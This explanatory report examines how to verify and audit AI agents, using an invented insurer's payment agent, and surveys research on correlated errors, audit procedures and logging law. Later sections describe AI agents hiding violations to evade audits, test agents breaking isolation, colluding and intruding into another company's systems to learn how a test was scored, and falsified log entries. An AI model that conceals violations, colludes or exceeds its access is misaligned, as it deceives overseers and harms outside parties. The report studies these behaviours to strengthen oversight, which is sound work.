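Han chose that correlation for illustration, but measurements on real models suggest that shared errors are common. Han cites a test of 14 open models in which 64.5 percent of the models' own errors survived self-checking, although the models caught the same errors when someone else presented them. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), which used questions about medical images, models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models, even when the source was hidden. Mixing vendors helps only partly. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a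 study in which combining models improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors were independent. The paper recommends measuring the correlation directly and repeating the measurement after every model update, because vendors train on overlapping data.

Errors that look different can also have the same cause. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), 34 partly correct programs for one problem failed their tests in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying flaw.

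Asking the same model several times has similar limits. *A Model-Conditional Audit of Decision-Valid Quotienting for Repeated LLM Verifiers* (2026) simulated a majority vote over five verdicts. The vote raised accuracy, averaged over right and wrong answers, by 11.0 percentage points when errors were independent and by 5.1 points when they shared a cause in the prompt. It lowered accuracy by 1.3 points when an attacker aligned the errors.

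In Thompson's experiments with generated code, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote a working password checker in every trial when the researcher supplied the tests and allowed a few retries. When the model also had to write the tests, it succeeded in none of 50 trials, largely because its tests were wrong. The requirements of the two tasks may have differed somewhat, but the result supports having someone other than the drafter write the insurer's test cases.

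An 80 percent catch rate is therefore meaningful only if the insurer measured it on the system's own mistakes. A rate measured on planted errors would not indicate whether mistakes like the outdated policy get caught.

### How much change a pipeline tolerates

Koomullil addresses a different kind of accumulation. A customer writes "dripping pipe" instead of "slow leak", the query vector moves a little, and each later layer may enlarge the difference until the decision changes. In Koomullil's bound, each layer has two numbers. The gain gᵢ limits how much layer i can enlarge a change, so that inputs a distance d apart give outputs at most gᵢd apart. The margin mᵢ is the distance the input can move before the layer's decision might change. A change reaches layer i multiplied by all the earlier gains, so the final decision is safe from any initial change smaller than

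$$B = \min_i \frac{m_i}{g_1 g_2 \cdots g_{i-1}}$$

Suppose three layers have margins of 0.12, 0.16 and 0.30, and the first two have gains of 2 and 3. The three quotients are 0.12, 0.16/2 = 0.08 and 0.30/6 = 0.05, so B is 0.05. This limit comes from the last layer, even though that layer has the largest margin.

A layer that outputs only a decision, such as "relevant" or "not relevant", has a gain of zero. As long as its decision stays the same, later layers receive the same input, and their margins don't affect the bound. The second layer in Koomullil's seven-layer example outputs only a decision, so the fourth layer's margin of 0.08 has no effect, and the bound is 0.12, the margin of the embedding layer.

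The bound assumes that every layer is a fixed function, that neighbouring layers measure distance the same way, and that each gain holds for every input within the margin. Lean has verified the two-layer case. For longer chains, Koomullil gives a written proof that Lean has not yet checked.

Language models fit these assumptions badly. If sampling gives two different outputs for an identical input, no finite gain exists. Text also has no natural measure of distance, since changing "14 days" to "40 days" alters two characters and can reverse a decision, while a complete paraphrase may leave it unchanged. Koomullil instead measures distance between embedding vectors, so on the input side the result covers only the rewordings someone has listed and tested. Testing also gives only a lower bound on the gain, because an untested input may cause a larger jump.

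Like repeatability, even a perfect bound would concern stability, not correctness.

### Three complete designs

Few publications describe a whole system, and fewer compare that system with a simpler one. In *From Prompts to Contracts*, Ahn and Kim (2026) built a harness that answers investors' questions about 25 Korean companies from their official filings and other public sources. In *Policy-Governed RAG*, Le Ray (2025) designed a system for regulated back offices that issues a signed receipt with every answer. Thompson's Dual-State framework keeps workflow state in ordinary software and uses a model only to write the content.

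| Design | The model's task | After a failed check | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahn and Kim | Phrase an answer from approved statements | A fixed template writes the answer | 120 runs for each of three versions |
| Le Ray | Answer from approved sources | The system declines and gives reasons | None, only targets |
| Thompson | Write program code | The model retries with the error message | 50 trials per model and task, with and without checks |

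Ahn and Kim's test comes closest to a comparison with an unseparated system. They used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, throughout and changed only what happened to its answer before it reached the reader. The rules forbade investment recommendations and the disclosure of internal identifiers.

| Version | Runs with a violation | Runs with a useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harness checks the answer, template as fallback | 0 | 120 of 120 |
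| Same rules, but only in the prompt | 30 | 120 of 120 |
| Separate filter that can edit or refuse | 0 | 88 of 120 |

All 30 violations occurred in the 30 runs whose questions were designed to provoke them. The prompt alone was enough to prevent violations in the 90 ordinary runs. For a company that expects hostile questions, this is good evidence against relying on prompts.

The test is weaker evidence for separation as a whole. Every version used the same separate software to select sources and approved statements, so the test measures only the value of the final check. The harness beat the filter mainly because it had a template to fall back on, and a filter with the same template might have done as well. The standard for "useful" must also be fairly loose, because in another test with the same model, only 62 of 90 runs met every requirement, including the expected structure and source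 references. Ahn and Kim also checked that each answer pointed to an approved statement, not that the statement was correct.

One of Thompson's models succeeded at a text-template task in 56 percent of trials without retries and 98 percent with up to three. Four independent attempts with a 56 percent success rate would include at least one success 96 percent of the time (1 − 0.44⁴), so most of the gain probably came from recognising failures and retrying, not from the error messages. This is still a benefit of a separate check, but it depends on a reliable test, which programmers have more often than claims handlers do.

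Le Ray's design requires every answer to have at least two independent sources and no detected contradiction. Its receipts record which checks ran, under which thresholds and on which evidence. Le Ray states that the receipts document the process, not the truth of the sources, and that using different verifiers is not enough to prevent correlated failures.

### Cost, delay and maintenance

Le Ray aims for a cost of at most 2.2 times that of ordinary retrieval-augmented generation and a response within 900 milliseconds for 95 percent of requests, but no measurements support these targets yet. Thompson measured 1.2 to 2.1 times the computation, and Koomullil roughly estimated 5 to 20 times for the most thorough certificates.

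Even the highest of these figures can be affordable. If reading a policy costs 22 cents, twenty times that is 4.40 euros, which adds 41,800 euros over 10,000 claims. Preventing eleven wrong payments of 3,800 euros each would cover the extra cost. Delay matters little for a claim that takes days anyway, and much of the delay may have causes other than checking. In a test without a language model, Ahn and Kim cut their average response time from 1,648 to 69 milliseconds by caching live source data.

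Building and maintaining the system can cost more than running it. If this costs 200,000 euros a year, it adds 80 cents per claim for an insurer with 250,000 claims and 100 euros per claim for one with 2,000. Le Ray considers the design suitable where an error costs more than 10,000 euros and unsuitable below 5,000, which would rule out the insurer's agent. These thresholds are estimates, and they don't account for volume. A small error repeated across thousands of claims can justify a check that a single error wouldn't.

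Maintenance largely means keeping the assumptions true. When the insurer changes clause 7.3, someone has to load the new wording, write and test rule version 4, and make sure that older losses still use version 3. When the model changes, someone has to measure again its reading errors and how often the reviewer misses them. The gateway has to cover any new payment route from the first day.

### How far a proof reaches into the world

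Some researchers want formal guarantees to cover far more than payments. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) defines a guaranteed safe AI system by three components. A *world model* describes how the system affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The world model needs only enough detail for the specification in question and should, if feasible, allow for more outcomes than can happen.

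The main objection, which predates the proposal, is that a proof depends on a model of the environment that the proof doesn't supply, so an error in the model carries over to the conclusion. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) points out that engineers verify ordinary software against a known model of the machine, whereas AI systems act in environments that their designers know only in part. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) likewise lists a model of the environment among the inputs to formal verification.

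The insurer can model its own ledger well enough to prove that no payment exceeds 5,000 euros. To prove that it pays only for genuine losses, it would have to model pipes, plumbers and dishonest customers. If the world model includes every possible lie, the verifier can't approve any payment that depends on a customer's word, but the guarantee doesn't cover any lies the model leaves out.

Software has a milder version of the same problem. *Containment Verification* (2026) proves properties of a simplified description of an agent's software rather than of the running Python program. The description omits timing, side channels and hardware. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues for a theoretical limit as well: every sound verification system has some individual cases it cannot handle, however much computing power it has. This limit is unlikely to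 affect a rule that compares a few dates and amounts.

The proposal has a good argument in its favour, since conditional proofs have already been valuable. Researchers proved that seL4, a small operating-system kernel, matches its specification, which gives strong protection against crashes even though the proof excludes hardware faults. Critics can also challenge the specific claims in a written world model, which they can't do with a general assurance that a system is safe. The disagreement is about how much of the possible harm passes through an interface that people can describe accurately. Nearly all of it does when the harm is money leaving an account, but much of the harm from a misjudged leak happens before any data reaches the system.

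### Whether stronger models make the parts unnecessary

Another view is that better models will make most of these parts redundant. Thompson's results give this some support. Phi4, a 14-billion-parameter model, wrote the password checker correctly in 98 percent of trials without retries, so the checking program could add almost nothing. GPT-5 resisted malicious instructions in Koomullil's preliminary test, which also fits this view.

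Chaturvedi and colleagues reply that hallucination must be "governed rather than waited out", and cite two mathematical results. One is that a model whose probabilities match its training data must hallucinate at a rate tied to the share of facts that appear only once in that data. The other is that every computable language model hallucinates on some inputs. Neither result settles this for the insurer, because the agent reads the policy instead of recalling it, and the inputs that must cause errors may never occur in a claim.

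Better models will make fewer errors, but a second model may catch a smaller share of them. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 models that wrote solutions with 15 that checked them. Stronger models wrote solutions with fewer obvious slips, and the checkers accepted their wrong solutions more often because the reasoning was consistent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models tend to make the same mistakes as one another. These results favour checks that use other evidence, such as the bank's records or the register of amendments.

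Stronger models will probably replace some parts of the system. An insurer that can rely on a model to read 40 pages carefully doesn't need to search within a single policy, and it may need fewer retries. But a payment limit, a fixed source for account numbers and a second writer restrict what the agent may do and give outsiders evidence of what it did. A customer in a dispute has no reason to accept the insurer's confidence in its model in their place.

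The insurer can test the other parts by switching them off one at a time on old claims and counting the errors. This test is less reliable for parts that guard against rare failures. If 400 claims produce no errors with such a part switched off, the true error rate could still be about 0.75 percent, or seven or eight wrong decisions a day at 1,000 claims a day.

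## Auditing a run afterwards

Even with good records, settling a dispute requires someone to decide which statement about the agent is in question, which records could confirm or refute it, and how to treat a missing record. Suppose the insurer told its regulator in April that "every payment in March met the rule". In June, it discovers that its agent paid 3,800 euros for the kitchen floor on 31 March, and an auditor has to examine the whole month.

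### Fixing the claim before reading the records

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, published in October 2026, calls a claim auditable if its author has specified four things in advance: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the claim, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The auditor must be able to obtain the records and know who wrote each one. "Our agent is safe" specifies none of this. The insurer's statement gives only the actions and the month, so the auditor rewrites it:

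| Element | The March claim |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | Rule version 3. Before each transfer, the checker must have approved that amount and that account under this version |
| Actions and period | Every transfer that the claims agent caused from 1 to 31 March 2026 |
| Records and writers | Payment log (harness), approval log (checker, run by a separate team), list of transfers (bank) |
| Decision rule | One of three verdicts: supported, contradicted or undecidable |

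The claim is *supported* if the evidence shows that the records include every action in scope and that each action met the policy. It is *contradicted* if the records show that at least one action in scope broke the policy. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the missing record.

The rewritten statement is narrower than what the insurer told the regulator. It covers neither valid claims that the agent refused nor payments that passed the check because the model had entered a wrong fact.

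The method comes from accounting. Under ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work, accountants must ask before accepting a job whether the criteria are suitable and whether they can obtain the evidence. Qian and Ge likewise want auditors to declare beforehand what evidence they will admit and how much risk they will tolerate. Two auditors may then still disagree, but readers can trace the disagreement to different evidence rules or risk limits. If the insurer instead chose its decision rule after seeing the results, it could count a line in the agent's own log as an approval.

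### The procedure in eight steps

1. *Fix the claim.* The insurer and the auditor agree on the four elements before anyone opens a log.
2. *Preserve the records.* The auditor copies the logs, has the insurer suspend scheduled deletion, and gets the list of transfers directly from the bank. A hash and a trusted timestamp for each copy make later changes detectable. The copies should include the rule text, the software versions and any approved exceptions. Ojewale and colleagues want organisations to log approvals and waivers with their reasons and scope, because an auditor otherwise can't tell an authorised exception from a violation.
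3. *Check integrity.* A program recomputes the hash chain and compares the result with the fingerprint that an outsider received in March. A match establishes that nobody has changed the entries since then.
4. *Reconcile with a second writer.* The program looks for a bank transfer behind every payment in the harness's log, which tests whether the recorded payments happened. It then looks for a log entry behind every bank transfer, which tests whether the log is complete. Finally, it matches each transfer with an approval by transaction number, amount and account.
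5. *Rebuild the provenance graph.* For each payment that fails to match, the auditor collects the clauses fetched, the exact input to the model, the draft and the source of every payment argument. Instrumented links count for more than declared ones.
6. *Re-run the deterministic checks.* The auditor runs rule version 3 on the stored values and looks up each quotation in the stored policy. For the kitchen floor, the checker blocks the payment.
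7. *Replay the model where possible.* New runs on the recorded input can establish how often the model repeats a mistake.
8. *Report what remains undecided.* The report names each missing record and says what the insurer should log in future.

Programs can run steps 3, 4 and 6 on every payment in the month. Steps 5 and 7 take much more work, so the auditor would do them only for exceptions and a small random sample of ordinary payments.

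Step 5 becomes harder when several agents share a task. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that planning and discussion are spread over many agents' contexts, and no single log contains the whole chain of reasoning. The insurer can prepare by having every component attach the same claim number and run number to its log entries.

### Four payments with different findings

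Suppose the bank lists 12,000 transfers for March from the account that the agent uses. The program matches 11,997 of them with both a log entry and an approval. The table lists one of these and the three exceptions:

| Transfer in the bank's list | Harness log | Approval log | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,150 euros, 4 March | Logged | Same amount and account, two seconds earlier | Met the rule |
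| 3,800 euros, 31 March | Logged | No approval, and the log is complete | Broke the rule |
| 2,400 euros, 17 March | Logged | Entries for that hour lost in a server move | Undecidable |
| 960 euros, 23 March | No entry | No approval | Undecidable |

The payment of 3,800 euros is enough to contradict the March claim, even if the harness's log contains the line "payment confirmed". *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* describes a similar invented case, in which a firm's policy requires a person to approve every external email with an attachment. For one such email, the agent's chat window logged a confirmation under an employee's name, but the separate server that issues permissions had none on file. The log entry establishes only that the chat window recorded a confirmation. The email broke the policy, even though the employee may well have wanted to send it.

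The surviving records contain no approval for the 2,400-euro payment, but the checker may have given one, so reporting a violation would be an error. The auditor should report the lost log as a record-keeping failure, separately from the verdict on the payment.

The 960-euro transfer is also hard to attribute because claims handlers use the same bank login as the agent. A handler may have made the transfer, the agent may have made it by an unlogged route, or the harness may have dropped the log entry. Shared credentials are common; Otsuka and colleagues cite a finding that 45.6 percent of organisations run agents on shared access keys. If the agent had its own login, the bank's list would show whether the agent or a handler made the transfer.

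One payment in 12,000 is enough for a verdict of "contradicted", which may seem harsh. Professional auditors usually decide how large an error has to be before it matters, but *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* deliberately leaves that question aside. The insurer could instead have claimed that at least 99.9 percent of its March payments met the rule. With one proven violation and two open cases, at most 3 of the 12,000 payments, or 0.025 percent, broke it. The 99.9 percent claim would be supported if the agent had no other way to pay, but the insurer would have to choose that wording before the audit.

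A payment based on a misread clause would be among the 11,997 matches, because the checker would have approved it. To find such payments, the auditor needs to test a separate claim, for example that the recorded leak type agrees with the plumber's report. The decision rule could require two claims handlers to read each report in a random sample without seeing the model's entry.

### Why support needs more evidence than refutation

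The proofs in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* assume two kinds of writer. The audited party, here the harness and the team that runs it, may leave actions out of its records but never invents any. Independent writers, such as the bank, accurately record everything that passes through them, and the audited party can't alter their records. A *world* is a possible history of March, including all the records, that fits these assumptions.

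A decision rule is *sound* if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false. Let R(w) be the records that the auditor reads in world w, and V the verdict of a sound rule. The central lemma is

$$R(w_1) = R(w_2),\quad \text{claim true in } w_1,\quad \text{claim false in } w_2 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; V = \text{undecidable}$$

The records are the same in both worlds, so the rule must return the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in w₂ and "contradicted" would be wrong in w₁, so the only correct verdict is "undecidable".

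Suppose that in one case the agent made 11,999 payments, all approved and logged. In a second case, it made the same payments plus an unapproved one that the harness didn't log. The harness's log is identical in both cases, so an auditor who reads only that log can't tell whether every payment was approved. The bank's list has 11,999 entries in the first case and 12,000 in the second, so it can be used to tell them apart.

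Refuting the claim takes much less evidence. The bank lists the transfer of 3,800 euros, the harness's log attributes it to the agent, and the complete approval log contains no approval for it. Together, these records show that the agent made the payment without approval, so the claim is false even if records of other payments are missing.

A sound rule can return "supported" only if the evidence would reveal any unapproved payment. Suppose that in every world, the agent could make one more unapproved payment without changing any independent record. Then for any world in which the claim is true, there is another in which the agent makes such a payment and the harness omits it from its log. All the records are the same in both worlds, but the claim is false in the second, so by the lemma a sound rule can never return "supported". Signing the harness's log doesn't help, because both worlds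 contain the same signed entries.

The same argument applies to what an approval covers. If the checker logged only claim numbers and amounts, the records would be the same even if it had approved a different bank account from the one that was paid. The insurer could then never use them to show that the money went to approved accounts, even if the approval log had an entry for every payment.

These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Even a complete list from the bank can't support the March claim if the agent could also pay through a second bank.

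The weakest assumption is that the audited party never invents log entries, since Dai and colleagues got a harness to invent them. If a harness can do this, an entry in its log does not prove that the agent made a payment, and the auditor needs a separate login or another independent record. The method is also untested on real audits. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proposes a suitable test, in which researchers would plant known violations, delete some of the records and count the correct verdicts.

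Sampling can't support a claim about every payment, since a random sample of 300 payments with no violations is still consistent with a violation rate of about 1 percent.

### How audits can change an agent's behaviour

Expecting an audit may change how an agent acts. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, working paper, October 2026) models an agent that can take a permitted or a forbidden action and can spend effort on hiding a forbidden one. The company that trains the agent decides how often to audit and how heavily its training objective penalises a detected violation. The paper is theoretical. It derives how an agent with these incentives would act and reports no experiment.

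In an invented example that illustrates the main result, an agent loses 10 points by hiding a violation and 100 points if an audit detects one. The audit detects 90 percent of open violations and 30 percent of hidden ones.

| | Audits of 10% of actions | Audits of 25% of actions |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of an open violation | 9 | 22.5 |
| Expected cost of a hidden violation | 13 | 17.5 |
| Agent that gains 12 points | Violates openly | Obeys |
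| Agent that gains 30 points | Violates openly, caught 9% of the time | Violates and hides it, caught 7.5% of the time |

When two agents are audited more often, one stops committing violations, but the other hides them and gets caught less often. Nordqvist (2026) points out in *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* that a falling detection rate among the remaining violators doesn't mean the problem has disappeared.

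Let p be the share of actions audited and S the penalty. For each way c of committing a violation, g_c is the gain after the cost of hiding, and d_c is the chance that an audit detects it. The agent obeys if

$$p \;\ge\; \frac{1}{S}\,\max_c \frac{g_c}{d_c}$$

For the agent that gains 30 points, the ratio is 30/0.9, or about 33, for an open violation and 20/0.3, or about 67, for a hidden one. Auditing 67 percent of actions would therefore deter it if the penalty were 100, and auditing 0.67 percent would be enough if the penalty were 10,000. A fine for a person can't exceed what that person owns, but a developer can write any penalty into a training objective, so rare audits could in principle deter every agent in the model.

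This works only under three conditions. First, the evidence has to survive attempts to hide it. If hiding reduced the chance of detection to zero, the agent would keep its 20 points whatever the penalty. Second, the agent must not be able to learn in advance which actions the company will audit. If it can find out with some effort, the company has to audit a minimum share of actions, and larger penalties don't lower that minimum. Third, the penalty has to be larger than the loss of the reward for the task. An agent that earns nothing for stopping at an impossible task loses nothing by trying a forbidden route, provided that trying takes no effort and the agent loses only that reward if caught. It would have something to lose if stopping earned credit.

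Gans and Holden caution that a nominal penalty may not change how a real agent ranks its options. The insurer doesn't train its model, so it can influence only the evidence and the timing. It can keep the approval log and the bank's list out of the agent's reach, and wait until April to draw the random sample for March. The same precautions work against dishonest employees, since the mechanisms in Gans and Holden's model also apply to people.

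*Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026), another theoretical paper, warns against adding automatic alerts without people to handle them. It finds that partial investment in AI monitoring can overload human reviewers instead of deterring violations. The false-alarm rate then matters as much as the detection rate.

### The investigation of OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and answered seven questions, agreed with the company, about events from 26 June to 13 July. Their scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the company's own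 investigation and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's infrastructure.

| Evidence | What the investigators had | What stayed uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Messages between agents | More than 70,000 messages and files | Messages sent through other channels, and possible deletions |
| Transcripts of single agents | About 1,300, including the agents' reasoning | Small gaps in most of them, and falsified entries in over 7 percent |
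| Conversations with OpenAI staff | Nine researchers | Claims that the investigators couldn't check |
| The main model involved | No access | Its behaviour in similar situations |

The investigators established from these records that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had communicated, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report, but the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

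OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, a method that could have missed agents that took part in other ways. After the investigators described this limitation, OpenAI searched more broadly for agents that had used the main message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were also in the first set. The investigators then drew 100 random messages and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection had produced well over 95 percent of the messages, and that the transcripts captured a little over 90 percent of the activity on the board. This is the reconciliation in step 4, although a sample of 100 leaves a margin of error of several percentage points and both sets of records came from OpenAI.

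*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades evidence by who could have altered it unnoticed. The agent's own account gets the lowest grade. Next come logs that the provider controls, which may be protected from tampering by the agent but not by the provider. The third grade is for records whose fingerprints an outsider has witnessed, which neither can later change unnoticed. The highest grade goes to records produced inside attested hardware, which also resist fabrication beforehand. OpenAI's records reach the second grade at best, and the falsified entries show that some weren't fully protected from the agents. The falsifications that the investigators found were all small tests and easy to recognise.

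OpenAI didn't copy the messages until 20 July, and by 19 July agents had obtained administrator rights on a system that held them. The investigators found no successful deletion and considered significant changes unlikely, but couldn't rule them out. Under the three-verdict rule, the claim "the agents stayed isolated from one another" is contradicted, since one authenticated exchange is enough to disprove it. The claim "no agent deleted a message" is undecidable, because a successful deletion might have left the same records.

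Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, says that recent incidents left plenty of evidence because current AI systems still seem relatively bad at hiding what they do. He argues that developers should protect recording systems as security-critical infrastructure, since agents may get better at hiding it. Gans and Holden apply their model to the same incident and conclude that evidence of the main violation survived, and that the problems were the size of the penalty and the timing of the checks. Because this incident partly motivated the model, it is only a weak test of it.

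Most transcripts were too long for people to read, often running to many millions of tokens. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol agents analyse them, using about $400,000 in credits that OpenAI supplied free. About 5 percent of the agents involved in the attack had also run on this model. The model's analyses contained serious errors, including a draft chart that left out a large amount of data and showed false differences between two datasets. In one case, the model summarised a deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. The investigators found no deliberate lie, but they doubted that they would have detected one.

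In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) ask how investigators could know that such a model was telling the truth about other agents. An auditor can at least measure the model's reliability by planting known events in some transcripts and counting how many the model finds. Qian and Ge count this work as part of the effort of verification, because an easy check is of little use if nobody knows how often it fails. The insurer's audit is easier, since ordinary software can match 12,000 payments without a model's judgement.

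Critics objected to the investigation's limits more than to its findings. Fortune (2026) reports questions about why the investigators had only six days on site and why OpenAI restricted the scope to the attack on Hugging Face. According to The Decoder, METR itself says that a thorough investigation needs complete transcripts, staff interviews, searches of the training data and the ability to run every model involved.

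### Logging law and standards

Several laws and standards will require or describe logging, but most are not yet in force or final:

| Rule | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Automatic recording of events in high-risk systems | Applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | International standard for AI system logging | Final draft in September 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | European standard for AI logging | Awaiting approval in September 2026 |
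| IETF agent identity draft (AIMS) | Identity, permissions and audit records of agents | Working draft in September 2026 |

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, adopted in July 2026, postponed this duty to December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III and to August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I. In the Act's original 2024 text, Articles 19 and 26 also require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. An insurer that kept its March logs for only six months could have deleted them by October, when a customer might still be disputing a payment.

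These duties may not apply to the insurer's agent. The insurance uses listed in Annex III of the 2024 text are risk assessment and pricing for life and health cover, not settling water damage claims. The insurer would still need the records to defend its decisions.

ISO/IEC 24970 reached the final-draft stage on 28 August 2026. ISO's final votes usually last eight weeks, so the standard may have passed since. On 29 September, the European standards bodies still listed prEN 18229-1 as under approval.

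The IETF, which develops internet standards, has moved faster on agent identity. In April, Otsuka and colleagues described the AIMS draft as an individual submission with unfinished security sections. By September, an IETF working group had adopted it. The draft requires tamper-evident audit records and doesn't treat a confirmation in a user interface as authorisation in itself. These requirements apply only to software that implements the draft and create no legal duty.

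According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, the draft's seven minimum log fields include the requested action but not the arguments that determine its effect. A compliant log could therefore record that the agent requested a payment without recording which account received it. The draft also leaves the policy and the criteria for compliance to each organisation. Article 12 also requires logs without specifying which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. An insurer could satisfy it with a log that only the harness writes and still be unable to support the claim that every payment met the rule. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* recommends that standards call for a named second writer for every type of consequential action and regular reconciliation of the two records.

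The same act requires, in Article 14, that people who oversee high-risk systems can understand the systems' limits and stay aware of their own tendency to trust automated output. An approval log isn't evidence of either. In a hospital example from Ojewale and colleagues, an AI assistant drafts doctors' notes and patients later miss follow-up care. Investigators then need to know how often doctors accepted the drafts almost unchanged. An insurer could similarly make its approval log more informative by recording how long claims handlers spend on each approval and how often they reject a payment.

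Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that independent auditors are becoming a key part of plans to control the most advanced AI systems, but the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. The auditors' verdicts will also depend on which claims they test and which records they can get from someone other than the company they audit.
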